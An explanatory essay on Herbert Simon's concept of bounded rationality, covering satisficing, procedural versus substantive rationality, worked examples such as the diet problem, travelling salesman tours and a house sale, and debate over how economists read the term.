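# Bounded rationality and its confusion with irrationality in behavioural economics

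## Rational choices and rational procedures

Bounded rationality is Herbert Simon's name for rational choice by agents with limited knowledge, time and computing power. Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist who worked in political science, economics, psychology and artificial intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term in 1957 as shorthand for a proposal to replace "economic man", the imaginary person at the centre of economic models. Economic man knows every option, foresees the consequences of each, and can do any calculation needed to find the best one. No real person has these abilities, and Simon wanted a theory of how people might still choose sensibly without them.

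The term "bounded rationality" is now common in economics and psychology, especially in behavioural economics, which draws on psychological evidence about how people decide. People use the term to mean different things. Much of the confusion arises because "rational" can describe either a choice or the thinking that led to it.

### Expected utility

Economists' standard account of rational choice under risk is expected utility maximisation: choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. Take a bet on a fair coin that costs you €10 on tails and pays you €20 on heads. Multiply each result by its probability and add:

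½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = +5

Refusing the bet is worth 0, so a person who cares only about average winnings should accept. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the average becomes ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, and accepting is no better than refusing.

The theory uses utilities instead of euros because the same sum can matter more to one person than to another. Someone who needs that €10 for the bus home might put the loss at −30 and the gain at +20. The average is then −5, so refusing is rational. In general, the value of a gamble is the sum of *p* × *u*(*x*) over its possible results *x*, where *p* is the probability of a result and *u*(*x*) is its worth to the chooser. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is some set of utilities for which this formula ranks gambles exactly as the person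 does. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorem does not require the person to calculate the sum, or to think at all.

A norm is the standard against which a researcher scores a judgement, such as expected utility or a rule of logic or probability. A bias is a systematic departure of judgements or choices from a norm. Simon's 1976 essay *From substantive to procedural rationality* contains an example. An experimenter shows people a random sequence of two symbols, 70% X and 30% O, and pays them for each correct prediction of the next one. Always predicting X would be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this, and the only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists. People instead predict X on about 70% of trials and O on the rest, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

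That is a bias by any definition. Whether it is also a mistake depends partly on what the people were doing. According to Simon, they assume the sequence has a pattern and try to extend it. This loses money when there is no pattern, but it is not obviously foolish to try.

Norms of this kind also take no account of the work needed to meet them. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped found the modern theory, described an awkward case in 1967, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a person must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things the person already knows, so complying fully with the theory would mean computing it, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

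### Two meanings of "rational"

Simon's 1976 essay distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Simon calls behaviour substantively rational when it is "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" within given conditions and constraints. The only relevant fact about the chooser is their goals. Given those goals, the rational choice depends only on the environment. It doesn't matter whether the chooser reaches it by calculation, habit or a lucky guess. Simon thought this explained why economists had been able to ignore psychology for so long. If people want profit and always choose whatever yields the most, an economist can predict their choices by studying the market, without studying how they think.

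Behaviour is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation", so its rationality depends only on the process that led to it. The distinction has little use for very easy choices. Simon gives the example of a person offered a quarter or a dime, where an observer can predict the choice but will learn almost nothing about the person's thinking. The distinction begins to matter when the best option is not obvious and the person has to gather and process information.

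That definition depends heavily on the word "appropriate", which Simon (1978) partly clarified two years later in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*. He described procedural rationality as the effectiveness of the procedures people use to choose, "in light of human cognitive powers and limitations". The standard for a procedure therefore has to be one that someone with those powers and limitations could meet, though people can still fall short of it.

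Simon observed that psychologists usually had the procedural sense in mind. They tended to call behaviour irrational when impulse or emotion drove it without enough thought. By this standard, a man who storms out of a shop in a rage is irrational even if the shop was overcharging him. A woman who spends a week comparing mortgages and chooses the second-best one has not acted on impulse, though she has missed the optimum by which economists judge rationality.

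The same behaviour could have different names in the two vocabularies. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker published an article on "irrational behavior" in markets, and Simon remarked in a footnote that he would call what Becker described as irrationality "bounded rationality".

### The cheapest diet and the shortest tour

Simon used two problems to show how much the substantive and procedural senses of rationality can differ. One was to find the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs. He wrote that this problem has only one substantively rational answer, given the prices, the nutritional content of each food and the required amount of each nutrient.

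Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) describes how the economist George Stigler tried in 1945 to find the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements, choosing from 77 foods. Stigler could see no direct method for finding the minimum, so he eliminated foods that some combination of others beat in every respect, then experimented with the rest. His diet cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. In 1947 George Dantzig devised the simplex method, a step-by-step procedure for solving linear programming problems such as this one. As a test, nine clerks with desk calculators applied it to Stigler's data. After about 120 working days between them, they found the true minimum of $39.69, which was 24 cents, or 0.6%, below Stigler's figure.

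Stigler's diet was wrong by the substantive standard, but it is hard to fault his reasoning, because the method that would have corrected his answer did not yet exist.

The diet problem also shows that an answer is optimal only for the problem as stated. In the early 1950s Dantzig used a computer to plan his own diet, looking for the most filling meals under 1,500 calories a day and measuring "filling" by the weight of the food minus its water. The data wrongly listed vinegar as containing no water, so the optimal diet included 500 gallons of it. Simon, who had helped build optimising models for factories, was aware of this limitation and asked only that the best decision in the model be a good decision in the real world.

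Simon's other problem was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every town on a list, given the distances between them. A shortest tour exists because the number of tours is finite. Once the starting town is fixed, the other *n* − 1 can follow in (*n* − 1)! orders. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are (*n* − 1)!/2 tours. For 10 towns there are 181,440. For 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer checking a billion tours a second would need nearly two years to check them all. For 25 towns it would need almost ten million years.

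Simon overstated the case when he concluded from this that computing the optimum was infeasible for problems "of any size and complexity", and would remain so on any computer in prospect. In 2025 a team including William Cook and Keld Helsgaun found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no shorter one exists, as the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports. They did this without listing every possible tour, of which there were roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. They used linear programming, the same technique that solved the diet problem, to compute a lower limit on the length of any tour, then raised that limit until it equalled the length of a tour they already had.

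The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* records that Helsgaun's search program produced a tour within an hour of receiving the data, and that this tour was less than 0.1 per cent longer than the shortest possible. By the next day he had a tour that was later proved optimal. The whole computation, most of it spent on the proof, took three months and about 44 years of processor time. Computer scientists would call Helsgaun's program an elaborate heuristic, meaning a method that usually finds good answers but does not guarantee them. In the study of human choice, the word has the narrower meaning of a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores some of the available information. An example is "Go next to the nearest town you have not yet visited", which uses a few distances and ignores the rest.

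So Simon's example needs restating. Listing every tour is hopeless, but clever methods can solve some enormous cases exactly. Nobody has a general method that is sure to be fast on every case. Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the travelling salesman belongs to a family of tens of thousands of problems, of which either all have fast methods or none do. Whether these fast methods exist is the unsolved P versus NP question. Most specialists expect that they don't, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his own confidence at 96%. He also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted a stronger conjecture, that some of these problems need time growing exponentially with their size, so even the hard cases may be less hard than Simon's generation supposed.

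None of this conflicts with the Korean result. If no fast general method exists, every method must eventually become too slow to use as the number of towns grows. In *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, Cook objects to the common conclusion that realistic examples therefore can't be solved exactly, which he says ignores nearly seventy years of mathematics. For Simon's argument, a problem is intractable if it is well defined but no feasible general procedure can be relied on to find its best solution. As far as anyone knows, the travelling salesman problem still qualifies. The Korean team wondered whether they had been lucky with that particular map.

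Simon argued that it makes no sense to prescribe the best solution to such a problem if no procedure can reach it with an acceptable amount of work. Computational mathematics can still rank procedures by how good their solutions are for the effort, given a machine that takes a stated time to add or multiply. An all-knowing being would not need this ranking, since it would see every consequence at once. Simon called computational mathematics a normative theory of procedural rationality because it sets standards, as expected utility theory does, but applies them to ways of reaching an answer. Where the best answer is out of reach, the standard is a good one. This leads to what Simon called satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it.

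### When a good procedure misses the best choice

If different standards apply to choices and procedures, a person can do well or badly by each. Suppose Mara has errands to run by car and wants the shortest route that starts and ends at home.

| | Shortest route | Longer route |
|---|---|---|
| **Good procedure** | She has three errands, so there are only three possible loops. She compares them and drives the shortest. | She has twelve errands, and about 240 million possible loops. She works her way round the edge of town, fits in the central stops as she passes them, and drives a few minutes more than she had to. |
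| **Bad procedure** | Furious after an argument, she drives off and takes the stops as they come into her head. The order happens to be the shortest. | She is just as furious, and crosses town four times. |

Psychologists use "irrational" for the cases in the bottom row of this table, where Mara acts out of temper instead of thinking. The right-hand column contains the cases where she misses the economists' optimum. Only one of the four cases fits both descriptions.

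Inferring "badly reasoned" from "not optimal" therefore requires the premise that good reasoning would have found the optimum. This is true when Mara has three errands, so if she takes a longer loop, it is fair to suspect that she did not think. The premise is false when she has twelve. Her method is sensible, and people who sketch such tours by eye do much the same, typically ending up only a few per cent over the shortest. Missing the optimum is evidence of bad reasoning only to the extent that the reasoner could have found it. Nor can good reasoning be inferred from reaching the optimum, as the lucky drive shows.

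The coin bet has the higher expected value, but a person who accepts it will still lose €10 half the time. By the expected-utility norm, someone who loses chose optimally and was unlucky. Simon sometimes used "substantively rational" more strictly, for the choice that suits what actually happens. In that sense, a producer who cannot foresee next year's price cannot be substantively rational about how much to grow. On either usage, the quality of the thinking is distinct from the result.

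People find it hard to judge the thinking behind a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and money gambles to their subjects, told them how each had turned out, and asked them to rate the thinking behind it. Although the subjects understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, they rated the same thinking as better when the result was good. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated one of these experiments, which had only 20 participants, with 692 participants and found the effect again.

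Simon's bounded rationality belongs in the top row of the table. The concept is needed mainly for the top right-hand case, in which someone deliberates sensibly but could not have been expected to find the best answer. Economists have mostly understood the term in one of two other ways. On the maximisation reading, bounded rationality is maximisation with the costs of information and thought added, so Mara's longer drive is optimal once her planning time is counted. On the irrationality reading, bounded rationality is people's departures from the norms of rational choice, so her longer drive is an error.

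## How Simon's limited chooser works

Simon published his first model of a limited chooser in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), two years before he introduced the term "bounded rationality". He called this agent a "choosing organism" and meant the theory to cover animals as well as people. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, call the model the first formal account of how such an agent chooses.

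Psychologists still knew too little about decision-making to supply such a theory, so Simon drew his hypotheses from everyday experience. His main empirical claim was that nobody had any evidence of people performing the standard theory's calculations when facing complex choices. He admitted that introspection could not settle whether they do, because the unconscious might be better at deciding than the conscious mind.

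### Looking for a good option

Simon's model has the same basic parts as standard models: options, the outcomes each option might lead to, and a pay-off for each outcome. He also distinguished all the options open to a person from those the person considers. Suppose Mara has a job interview across town at nine. She could take the bus, the train or her bicycle, or get a lift from a neighbour who drives that way every morning. She doesn't know about the neighbour's commute, so she considers only the first three options. The outcomes are her possible arrival times.

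To maximise expected utility, Mara would need a value for every possible arrival time and its probability under each option. Under a more cautious rule, called max-min, she would not need probabilities. She would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she would still have to work out every option's worst outcome.

Simon cut the pay-off down to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The aspiration level is the line between them, which for Mara is arriving by nine. She then follows three steps:

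1. Pick out the satisfactory outcomes, which here means any arrival by nine.
2. Examine the options one at a time, looking for one whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.
3. Take the first such option and stop.

The bus could get Mara there at any time between 8:35 and 9:10, so she rejects it. The train arrives between 8:45 and 8:55, so she takes it and never checks the cycle route. In Simon's notation, *S*′ is the set of satisfactory outcomes and *S*ₐ is the set of outcomes that option *a* might produce. Mara is looking for an option *a* whose *S*ₐ lies entirely inside *S*′.

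This procedure reduces the information she has to gather as well as the arithmetic she has to do. She can start with a rough idea of what each option might lead to, and find out more only where it could change whether an option passes. She doesn't need to know, for example, how often the train arrives at 8:45 and how often at 8:55, because that wouldn't change whether the train passes.

Taken literally, the rule is very strict, since even a reliable train sometimes breaks down. In one of the looser versions in Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the chooser accepts an option if the chance of an unsatisfactory outcome is low enough. That is closer to how people treat trains, though the chooser needs at least a rough sense of the probabilities.

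Simon gave two reasons why a chooser might use only two grades of outcome, even though people care about finer differences. The first is that the chooser may never have two satisfactory options at once. In his example, someone selling a house would be satisfied with $15,000 but would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Buyers may come one at a time, however, and the seller may have to answer each before hearing from the next. The second reason is that two grades can be a fair approximation when improvements beyond the threshold matter much less than reaching it, as when Mara gains little by being fifteen minutes early instead of five.

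Simon compared his rule to the distinction between feasible and optimal plans in linear programming, the technique that solved the diet problem. A feasible plan meets all the stated requirements, and an optimal plan is the best of the feasible ones. A satisficer adds a minimum pay-off to the requirements and then looks for any feasible plan. For example, someone content to eat adequately for $40 a year could have accepted George Stigler's diet without looking for a cheaper one.

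### A hundred lines of chess

Simon thought that chess players often choose moves this way in the middle and end of a game. A player suspects that a move leads to a clearly won position, and tests it by imagining the opponent's replies. The player makes the move if every reply still leads to a won position, and otherwise considers a different one. The player needs to find a good move, but does not have to show that it is the best.

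Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions to see how much work it could save. He estimated that the rules allowed about 10²⁴ possible sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each side, which is roughly what thirty legal choices at each move would give. With the search method just described, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position.

This was a rough estimate from two positions that Simon analysed himself, and they probably suited the method. In the 1953 draft he described a similar exercise with two "combinations", a chess term for forcing sequences in which threats leave the opponent few sensible replies, whereas a quiet position leaves many. Simon said that the saving depended on facts about the game, because a player must be able to recognise a large enough share of the won positions as won.

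Chess computers later succeeded with a method that Simon had contrasted with his own, a general evaluation function, which gives every position a score and therefore requires much subtler judgements than "won", "drawn" or "lost". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used such a function and examined around 200 million positions a second. Simon was trying to solve the problem of a person who can examine perhaps a hundred lines and so cannot copy that method.

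### When nothing is good enough

The three steps don't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. If Mara finds that none of her three options will reliably get her across town by nine, she can lower her aspiration level by asking to start the interview at half past. She can also ask around for other ways to travel, and perhaps learn about the neighbour.

In Simon's model, aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. The set of options under consideration can also change, widening when the search goes badly and narrowing when it goes well. Simon suggested that a more persistent organism would rely more on widening its options and less on lowering its aspirations. Over a series of choices, these adjustments would tend to leave the chooser with at least one satisfactory option, but not very many.

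Simon had some informal evidence that people widen their options. He gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not compute. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options he allowed and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the event. Inventing options is a sensible response to a dangerous gamble, but an experimenter who scored only the permitted answers would have missed it.

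Simon accepted that if the pay-off and the cost of finding more options were both measurable in money, one could calculate how persistently a chooser should search. But he wrote that "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs". He treated how to act sensibly without that knowledge as a separate question from what a better-informed chooser would do. He also allowed that a person might set an aspiration level rationally, and that comparing two procedures usually requires a broader standard that covers both.

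### Several goals without a common scale

Expected utility theory gives each outcome a single number. This is awkward for someone choosing between jobs that differ in salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, because they may not know how much salary a better climate is worth. Simon's solution was to set a separate aspiration level for each goal and accept an option only if it meets them all. If *Vᵢ* is how well a job does on goal *i* and *kᵢ* is the aspiration level for that goal, the job is satisfactory when *Vᵢ* ≥ *kᵢ* for every *i*.

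Suppose Mara wants at least €40,000 a year and a commute of no more than 45 minutes. She can accept a job paying €42,000 with a 40-minute commute without deciding how many euros a minute is worth. But she would also reject a job paying €80,000 with a 46-minute commute. Most people would make an exception for that job, which suggests that they can make some trade-offs even if they have no complete scale for comparing pay with commuting time. They could also end up accepting it by relaxing their commute limit after seeing the salary.

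The same method works for a group, where each member may have a minimum they will accept and the members need not agree on how to add up their interests. It also works for uncertain outcomes if the chooser treats each possible result of an option as a separate goal and requires every result to reach a guaranteed minimum.

The economist Reinhard Selten later developed these ideas into aspiration adaptation theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a chooser in Selten's model has several goals that cannot easily be combined into one ranking. The chooser has an aspiration level for each goal and raises or lowers it according to what is feasible. The encyclopedia also describes how machine-learning engineers compromise when they have several measures of performance and no sound way to combine them. They maximise one measure, such as accuracy, and require the others only to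 be acceptable.

### Selling a house

Simon returned to the house sale in an appendix, where he compared an optimising seller with a satisficing one. He used algebra, but a small numerical example shows the difference.

Suppose someone selling a house will receive one offer a week for four weeks. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 100,000 and 200,000 euros, whatever the earlier offers were. The seller must accept or refuse each offer before the next one comes, cannot go back to an earlier buyer, and has to take the fourth offer if the house is still unsold. Prices below are in thousands of euros.

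If the seller accepts any offer above a threshold *t*, the chance that a given week's offer exceeds *t* is (200 − *t*)/100, and the average accepted offer is (200 + *t*)/2.

An optimiser works backwards from the last week:

- **Week 4:** The seller must take whatever comes, which will be 150 on average.
- **Week 3:** Refusing is therefore worth 150, so the seller should accept anything higher. Half of all offers are higher, and these average 175. Entering week 3 with the house unsold is worth ½ × 175 + ½ × 150 = 162.5.
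- **Week 2:** The threshold is 162.5. An offer beats it 37.5% of the time, with an average of 181.25. Entering week 2 is worth 0.375 × 181.25 + 0.625 × 162.5 ≈ 169.5.
- **Week 1:** The threshold is 169.5. An offer beats it about 30.5% of the time, with an average of about 184.8. The whole sale is worth 0.305 × 184.8 + 0.695 × 169.5 ≈ 174.2.

Simon derived the general rule that the best threshold on any day equals the average price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offer and choosing optimally from then on.

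A satisficer could pick one aspiration level and keep it for the first three weeks. With an aspiration of 160, each of those weeks has a 40% chance of bringing a satisfactory offer, and satisfactory offers average 180. The chance of getting none is 0.6³ = 0.216, in which case the seller takes the last offer. The expected price is

0.784 × 180 + 0.216 × 150 ≈ 173.5

This is only 0.7 below the optimum. Aspirations much too high or too low give a lower expected price. At 190, the seller has a 0.9³ = 0.729 chance of reaching the last week, and the expected price is 0.271 × 195 + 0.729 × 150 ≈ 162.2. At 110, the seller almost always sells early, and the expected price is 0.999 × 155 + 0.001 × 150 ≈ 155.0.

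| Rule | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Expected price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal thresholds | 169.5 | 162.5 | 150 | 174.2 |
| Fixed aspiration of 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 173.5 |
| Falling aspiration | 190 | 170 | 150 | 171.8 |
| Fixed aspiration of 190 | 190 | 190 | 190 | 162.2 |
| Fixed aspiration of 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 155.0 |

A satisficer who sets any fixed aspiration between 150 and 175 gets an expected price within 2.5 of the optimum. But a seller who knows nothing about the market cannot tell that 160 is a good aspiration and 190 a bad one.

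Simon expected a real seller to start with a high price, watch the offers, and gradually move the price until an offer was acceptable, "without ever making probability calculations". The falling aspiration in the table is a crude version of this. The seller starts at 190, which is far too high, but lowers it by 20 each week and gets an expected price of 171.8. Lowering the aspiration recovers most of what the seller would have lost by sticking to 190.

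The optimiser needs to know much more than the satisficer. The optimiser's plan is easy enough to carry out, because the seller just compares each offer with a number. But to find the right numbers, the seller has to know how many offers will come and how likely each price is in every remaining week, which Simon called "virtually complete information" about future offers. The satisficer needs a rough idea of a reasonable price and the ability to notice when offers fall short of it.

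The optimiser's advantage also depends on that information being correct. Suppose the seller calculates the thresholds for offers between 100 and 200, but the offers really range from 80 to 180. The seller can then expect about 148.9 using the thresholds above, compared with 149.5 using a fixed aspiration of 160. The best plan for the true range would have given 154.2. An optimiser could try to learn the range from the offers, but would first need to know how likely different ranges were, and the calculation would become harder. Economists developed such calculations into optimal search theory.

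In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described this as a general choice between two kinds of approximation. One simplifies the problem until its optimum is computable, and the other keeps more of the real problem and accepts a solution that is good enough. The figure of 174.2 is the best anyone can do with exactly four independent offers from a known range, but a real seller might also wonder whether a buyer would go higher, or whether to repaint the kitchen.

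### Mind and environment

The 1955 paper was mainly about the chooser. Simon had promised a sequel about the environment, and published it in 1956 as *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*. It describes a simple organism that wanders along branching paths, can see a few steps ahead, and can survive only a limited time without eating. When it is hungry, it explores until it sees food and then heads for it; otherwise it can rest.

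In his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, Simon describes this model as a workable design for a creature that meets several needs without superhuman intelligence. He liked it so much that he wrote a short story based on it. The hero, Hugo, lives alone in an enormous castle. Each room has four or five glass exit doors that lock behind him, and he can see five or six doors ahead. Some rooms contain a table with a meal on it. When Hugo gets hungry, he looks through the doors for a table. If he sees none, he walks into another room, which takes nearly ten minutes, and looks again. He usually finds a table within an hour or two and has never searched for more than four hours before seeing one.

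Simon remarks that Hugo could have estimated how common the meals were if he had known more mathematics. Suppose each room has four exits, Hugo can see five rooms ahead along every path, and meals are placed at random in one room in 5,000. If paths never meet, each move brings 4⁵ = 1,024 new rooms into view. The chance that none of them has a meal is 0.9998¹⁰²⁴, or about 81%, so each move gives him a 19% chance of seeing one. On average he will see a meal after five or six rooms, or less than an hour's walk. His chance of walking through 24 rooms (about four hours) without seeing one is less than 1%.

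If Hugo could see only four rooms ahead, each move would reveal 256 new rooms, and his chance of going four hours without seeing a meal would rise to about 29%. Making the meals four times rarer would have the same effect. How well his simple procedure works therefore depends on both how far he can see and how much food there is.

Hugo's aspirations also rise when food is plentiful. One day he finds rye bread on a table, realises that he would prefer French bread, and soon finds some further on. Later he develops a taste for ripe olives. At first the extra searching does him no harm, because it only takes up time that he had spent wandering and daydreaming, which was about ten hours a day. It remains harmless only as long as enough tables have the food he wants.

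Simon later illustrated the same idea with a pair of scissors. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, quote his 1990 statement that the two blades shaping rational behaviour are "the structure of the task environments and the computational capabilities of the actor". They note that scissors cut only when both blades work together, and conclude that a strategy is rational or irrational only in relation to a particular environment. In the house sale, for example, an aspiration of 160 is a good one when offers range from 100 to 200. If no buyer will pay more than 150, a seller who sticks to 160 will refuse every offer until the last.

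Simon's theory therefore explains how limited creatures succeed. Hugo's short sight helps explain how he finds his dinner, as do the number of tables and his habit of walking on when he sees none. The theory also allows for failure. Hugo could starve in a poorer castle, and a seller can set an unreasonable price and refuse to change it. Todd and Gigerenzer go further and argue that evolution and learning can shape the mind to take advantage of patterns in the environment, an idea that later research on heuristics has pursued.

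### What Simon left open

Simon's 1955 model is closer to a framework than to a finished theory. He did not say where a person's first aspiration level comes from, or how far it moves after a success or a failure. He called the rule that aspirations rise when search is easy and fall when it is hard a "vague principle", and said it could be made precise in several ways. He also did not say when a person who finds nothing satisfactory will lower their aspiration level and when they will look for more options.

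The order of search also matters, because the chooser takes the first satisfactory option. Simon acknowledged that the model cannot predict which of several winning moves a chess player will make, since nobody had a theory of the order in which players examine moves. This problem does not arise in a house sale, because the buyers arrive in a definite order.

These gaps make the model less precise than standard theory. In his Nobel lecture, Simon conceded that the classical theory was strikingly simple. Theories of bounded rationality assume much less about people's abilities, but they make fewer predictions. In particular, they do not imply that a firm will expand production until the cost of one more unit equals the revenue from it, as a profit-maximising firm would. Simon argued, however, that nobody had directly observed firms doing this. The broader patterns that economists cited in support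 of the classical theory, such as people buying less of something when its price rises, were equally compatible with bounded rationality.

That reply defends satisficing against the charge that the data refute it, but it does not show that people satisfice. The theory is also easy to fit to the facts afterwards. If a seller accepts 112, an observer can say the seller's aspiration must have been 112 or lower, and could have said something similar about any other price. To test the theory, a researcher has to find out the aspiration before the offer arrives, or commit in advance to a rule for how it will change.

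## Why the term allows more than one reading

Later writers filled the gaps in Simon's model in their own ways, and they could also interpret its name differently. "Limited" and "bounded" can describe either where something stops or how far it fails. A limited edition is a complete book printed in small numbers, while a limited success is partly a failure. Bounded rationality can likewise mean rationality exercised within bounds or rationality that falls short. Simon's own writings give some support to both senses.

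### Two managers and a playground

In his Nobel lecture, Simon traced his theory to a puzzle he met in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds. Their heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims and not to be competing for power, yet they kept disagreeing about how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising children's play.

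According to Simon's economics textbooks, the managers should move money to whichever activity gains more from the next dollar, until the gains are equal. He concluded that they couldn't, because nobody could measure what an extra dollar achieved in either activity. The managers also saw playgrounds differently, the public works manager as green space in a crowded city and the recreation manager as a place where children could play with adult help.

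Each manager may have reasoned sensibly from what he knew, which would be rationality within bounds. Their budget could still be worse than one drawn up by someone with full information, and by that comparison the managers' rationality fell short.

### From "intendedly rational" to "bounded rationality"

Such observations became the theme of Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. His 1955 paper refers back to the book in describing what he called an apparent paradox. Theories of firms and administration deal with people who are at least "intendedly" rational, meaning that they try to be. But if they had all the abilities of economic man, most of the problems of organising them would disappear. A firm has specialists, departments and chains of command partly because nobody in it can know and work out everything. Simon therefore needed a theory of people who try to be rational but don't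 fully succeed, and "intendedly rational" describes them in both respects.

Historians disagree about whether Herbert Simon's 1947 book already contains the theory of bounded rationality. Egidi (2017), in *Paths in contemporary economics and sciences of artificial intelligence*, says that Simon first developed the idea in his doctoral dissertation, which became the book. Barros (2010), in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, calls that dating an anachronism. In the book, Simon lists limits on what people know: they consider only a few of their options, have fragmentary knowledge of the consequences, and have to imagine how much they will value them. But he also tells administrators to choose whatever produces the largest result from the resources they have, which is maximisation. On Barros's account, Simon was still applying economic theory to a new field in 1947, and turned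 against it only in the 1950s, when he added limits on computation.

Someone who knows little can still maximise on the basis of what they know, for example when betting on a coin without knowing whether it is fair, but someone who cannot do the necessary calculation can maximise only by luck. If Barros is right, economists who treat bounded rationality as maximisation with poor information are close to Simon's position in 1947, though not to his later one.

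In the 1955 paper, Simon wrote of "limited" and "approximate" rationality, which he contrasted with the "global" rationality of economic man. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" two years later in his book *Models of Man*. Barros quotes the principle Simon attached to the term there: the mind's capacity to solve complex problems is very small compared with the size of the problems it would have to solve for behaviour to be objectively rational.

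Simon had no settled vocabulary to choose from. Klaes and Sent (2005), in *A Conceptual History of the Emergence of Bounded Rationality*, found "limited intelligence" in use in 1840 and "finite intelligence" in 1880. Writers in the first half of the twentieth century tried "incomplete", "limited" and "approximate" rationality. Some of these terms fell out of use, while "limited intelligence" later returned with a more specific meaning. The move from "intelligence" to "rationality" probably made the ambiguity worse, because limited intelligence is a lack of ability, whereas limited rationality could also be a failure to use the ability one has.

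### What Simon's texts support

The maximisation reading has some basis in the opening pages of Simon's 1955 paper. He argued there that part of what economists call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". An animal's top speed restricts what it can do just as a river or a fence does, and he suggested that limits on computation could enter the definition of rational choice in the same way. He referred to such limits as givens "in an optimization problem". An economist could reasonably read this as support for keeping the mathematics of maximisation and adding a few constraints.

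Simon also conceded in his Nobel lecture that, in the long run, choice by aspiration levels that adapt to experience might be equivalent to optimal choice once the costs of search are counted. If so, a maximising model could predict what a satisficer eventually chooses, even though it misdescribed how the satisficer reached that choice.

The irrationality reading also has support in the 1955 paper, on the same page as the remark about constraints. There Simon called human attempts at rationality "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the global kind. An approximation can be measured against what it approximates, as psychologists do when they record departures from a norm. Simon added that people's approximations may not be the best available, even at a level of complexity they can handle. This possibility counts against the assumption that people make optimal use of their limited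 abilities, and it allows for avoidable mistakes.

The clearest support comes from Simon's Nobel lecture, where he said that *Administrative Behavior* had largely treated bounded rationality as "a residual category", in which rationality was bounded "when it falls short of omniscience". A residual category contains whatever is left after something else has been defined, so this one includes the satisficing house seller, the person who misjudges a probability, and the man who storms out of a shop in a rage, since none of them is omniscient. Simon regarded this as a defect. He said that the theory had needed a more positive account of how people choose, and that his papers of 1955 and 1956 began to supply one through search and satisficing.

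Of Simon's 1955 and 1956 papers, economists mostly encountered only the first. The 1955 article, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, starts with global rationality and then simplifies it. The 1956 article, published in the *Psychological Review*, describes a simple creature that finds enough food by modest means. Barros reports Simon's remark that economists usually cite the 1955 paper for bounded rationality and satisficing, and finds this curious because neither term appears in it. Someone who read only that paper would learn more about what choosers lack than about the environments in which they can manage without it.

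### A term defined by what it is not

Barros thinks the positive account never fully replaced the negative one. He argues that bounded rationality is the practical impossibility of global rationality, so nobody can define it without first defining global rationality. Similarly, a reader who knows only that a book is non-fiction knows that it isn't a novel, but not whether it is a memoir or a gardening guide.

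According to Barros, this vagueness helped the term spread. Economists who agreed on little except that global rationality was unrealistic could all use it, and even defenders of the standard theory found uses for it. Simon's collected economic papers are titled *Models of Bounded Rationality*, and Barros takes the plural as a sign that the term did not refer to a single model.

Barros also gives other causes, including that Simon shared the economists' taste for formal models of individual choice, belonged to the elite Cowles Commission and Econometric Society, and won the Nobel Prize in 1978. A chart by Klaes and Sent shows use of "bounded rationality" taking off between 1975 and 1980. Simon introduced "procedural rationality" in 1976, but it never became nearly as popular. That fits Barros's hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because "bounded rationality" had a nineteen-year head start and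 the prize drew attention to it.

Barros prefers "procedural rationality" as the name for Simon's view because it covers what Simon proposed as well as what he rejected. Satisficing and search are procedures, and Simon worked them out partly by trying to program computers to solve problems as people do. A program has to specify what information to use, what to examine next and when to stop, which the phrase "boundedly rational" does not do.

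Simon's autobiography partly supports the sharp division Barros draws between bounded and procedural rationality. In a passage Barros quotes, Simon admits that the case for bounded rationality in economics had been "largely negative", and says that the distinction between substantive and procedural rationality gave him a chance to sketch the positive theory. But Simon went on using both terms, often treating models of bounded rationality as those in which people satisfice. He wrote in 1997 that a theory of bounded rationality "is necessarily a theory of procedural rationality". Barros concedes that Simon might not have accepted so sharp a division.

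Calling the concept "procedural rationality" instead of "bounded rationality" would remove the confusion with irrationality, because Simon's definition of procedural rationality requires appropriate deliberation, which excludes an angry impulse. The new name would do less to rule out reading the concept as maximisation, since an economist could still define the appropriate procedure as the one that gives the best results for the resources it uses.

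### Each term depends on the other

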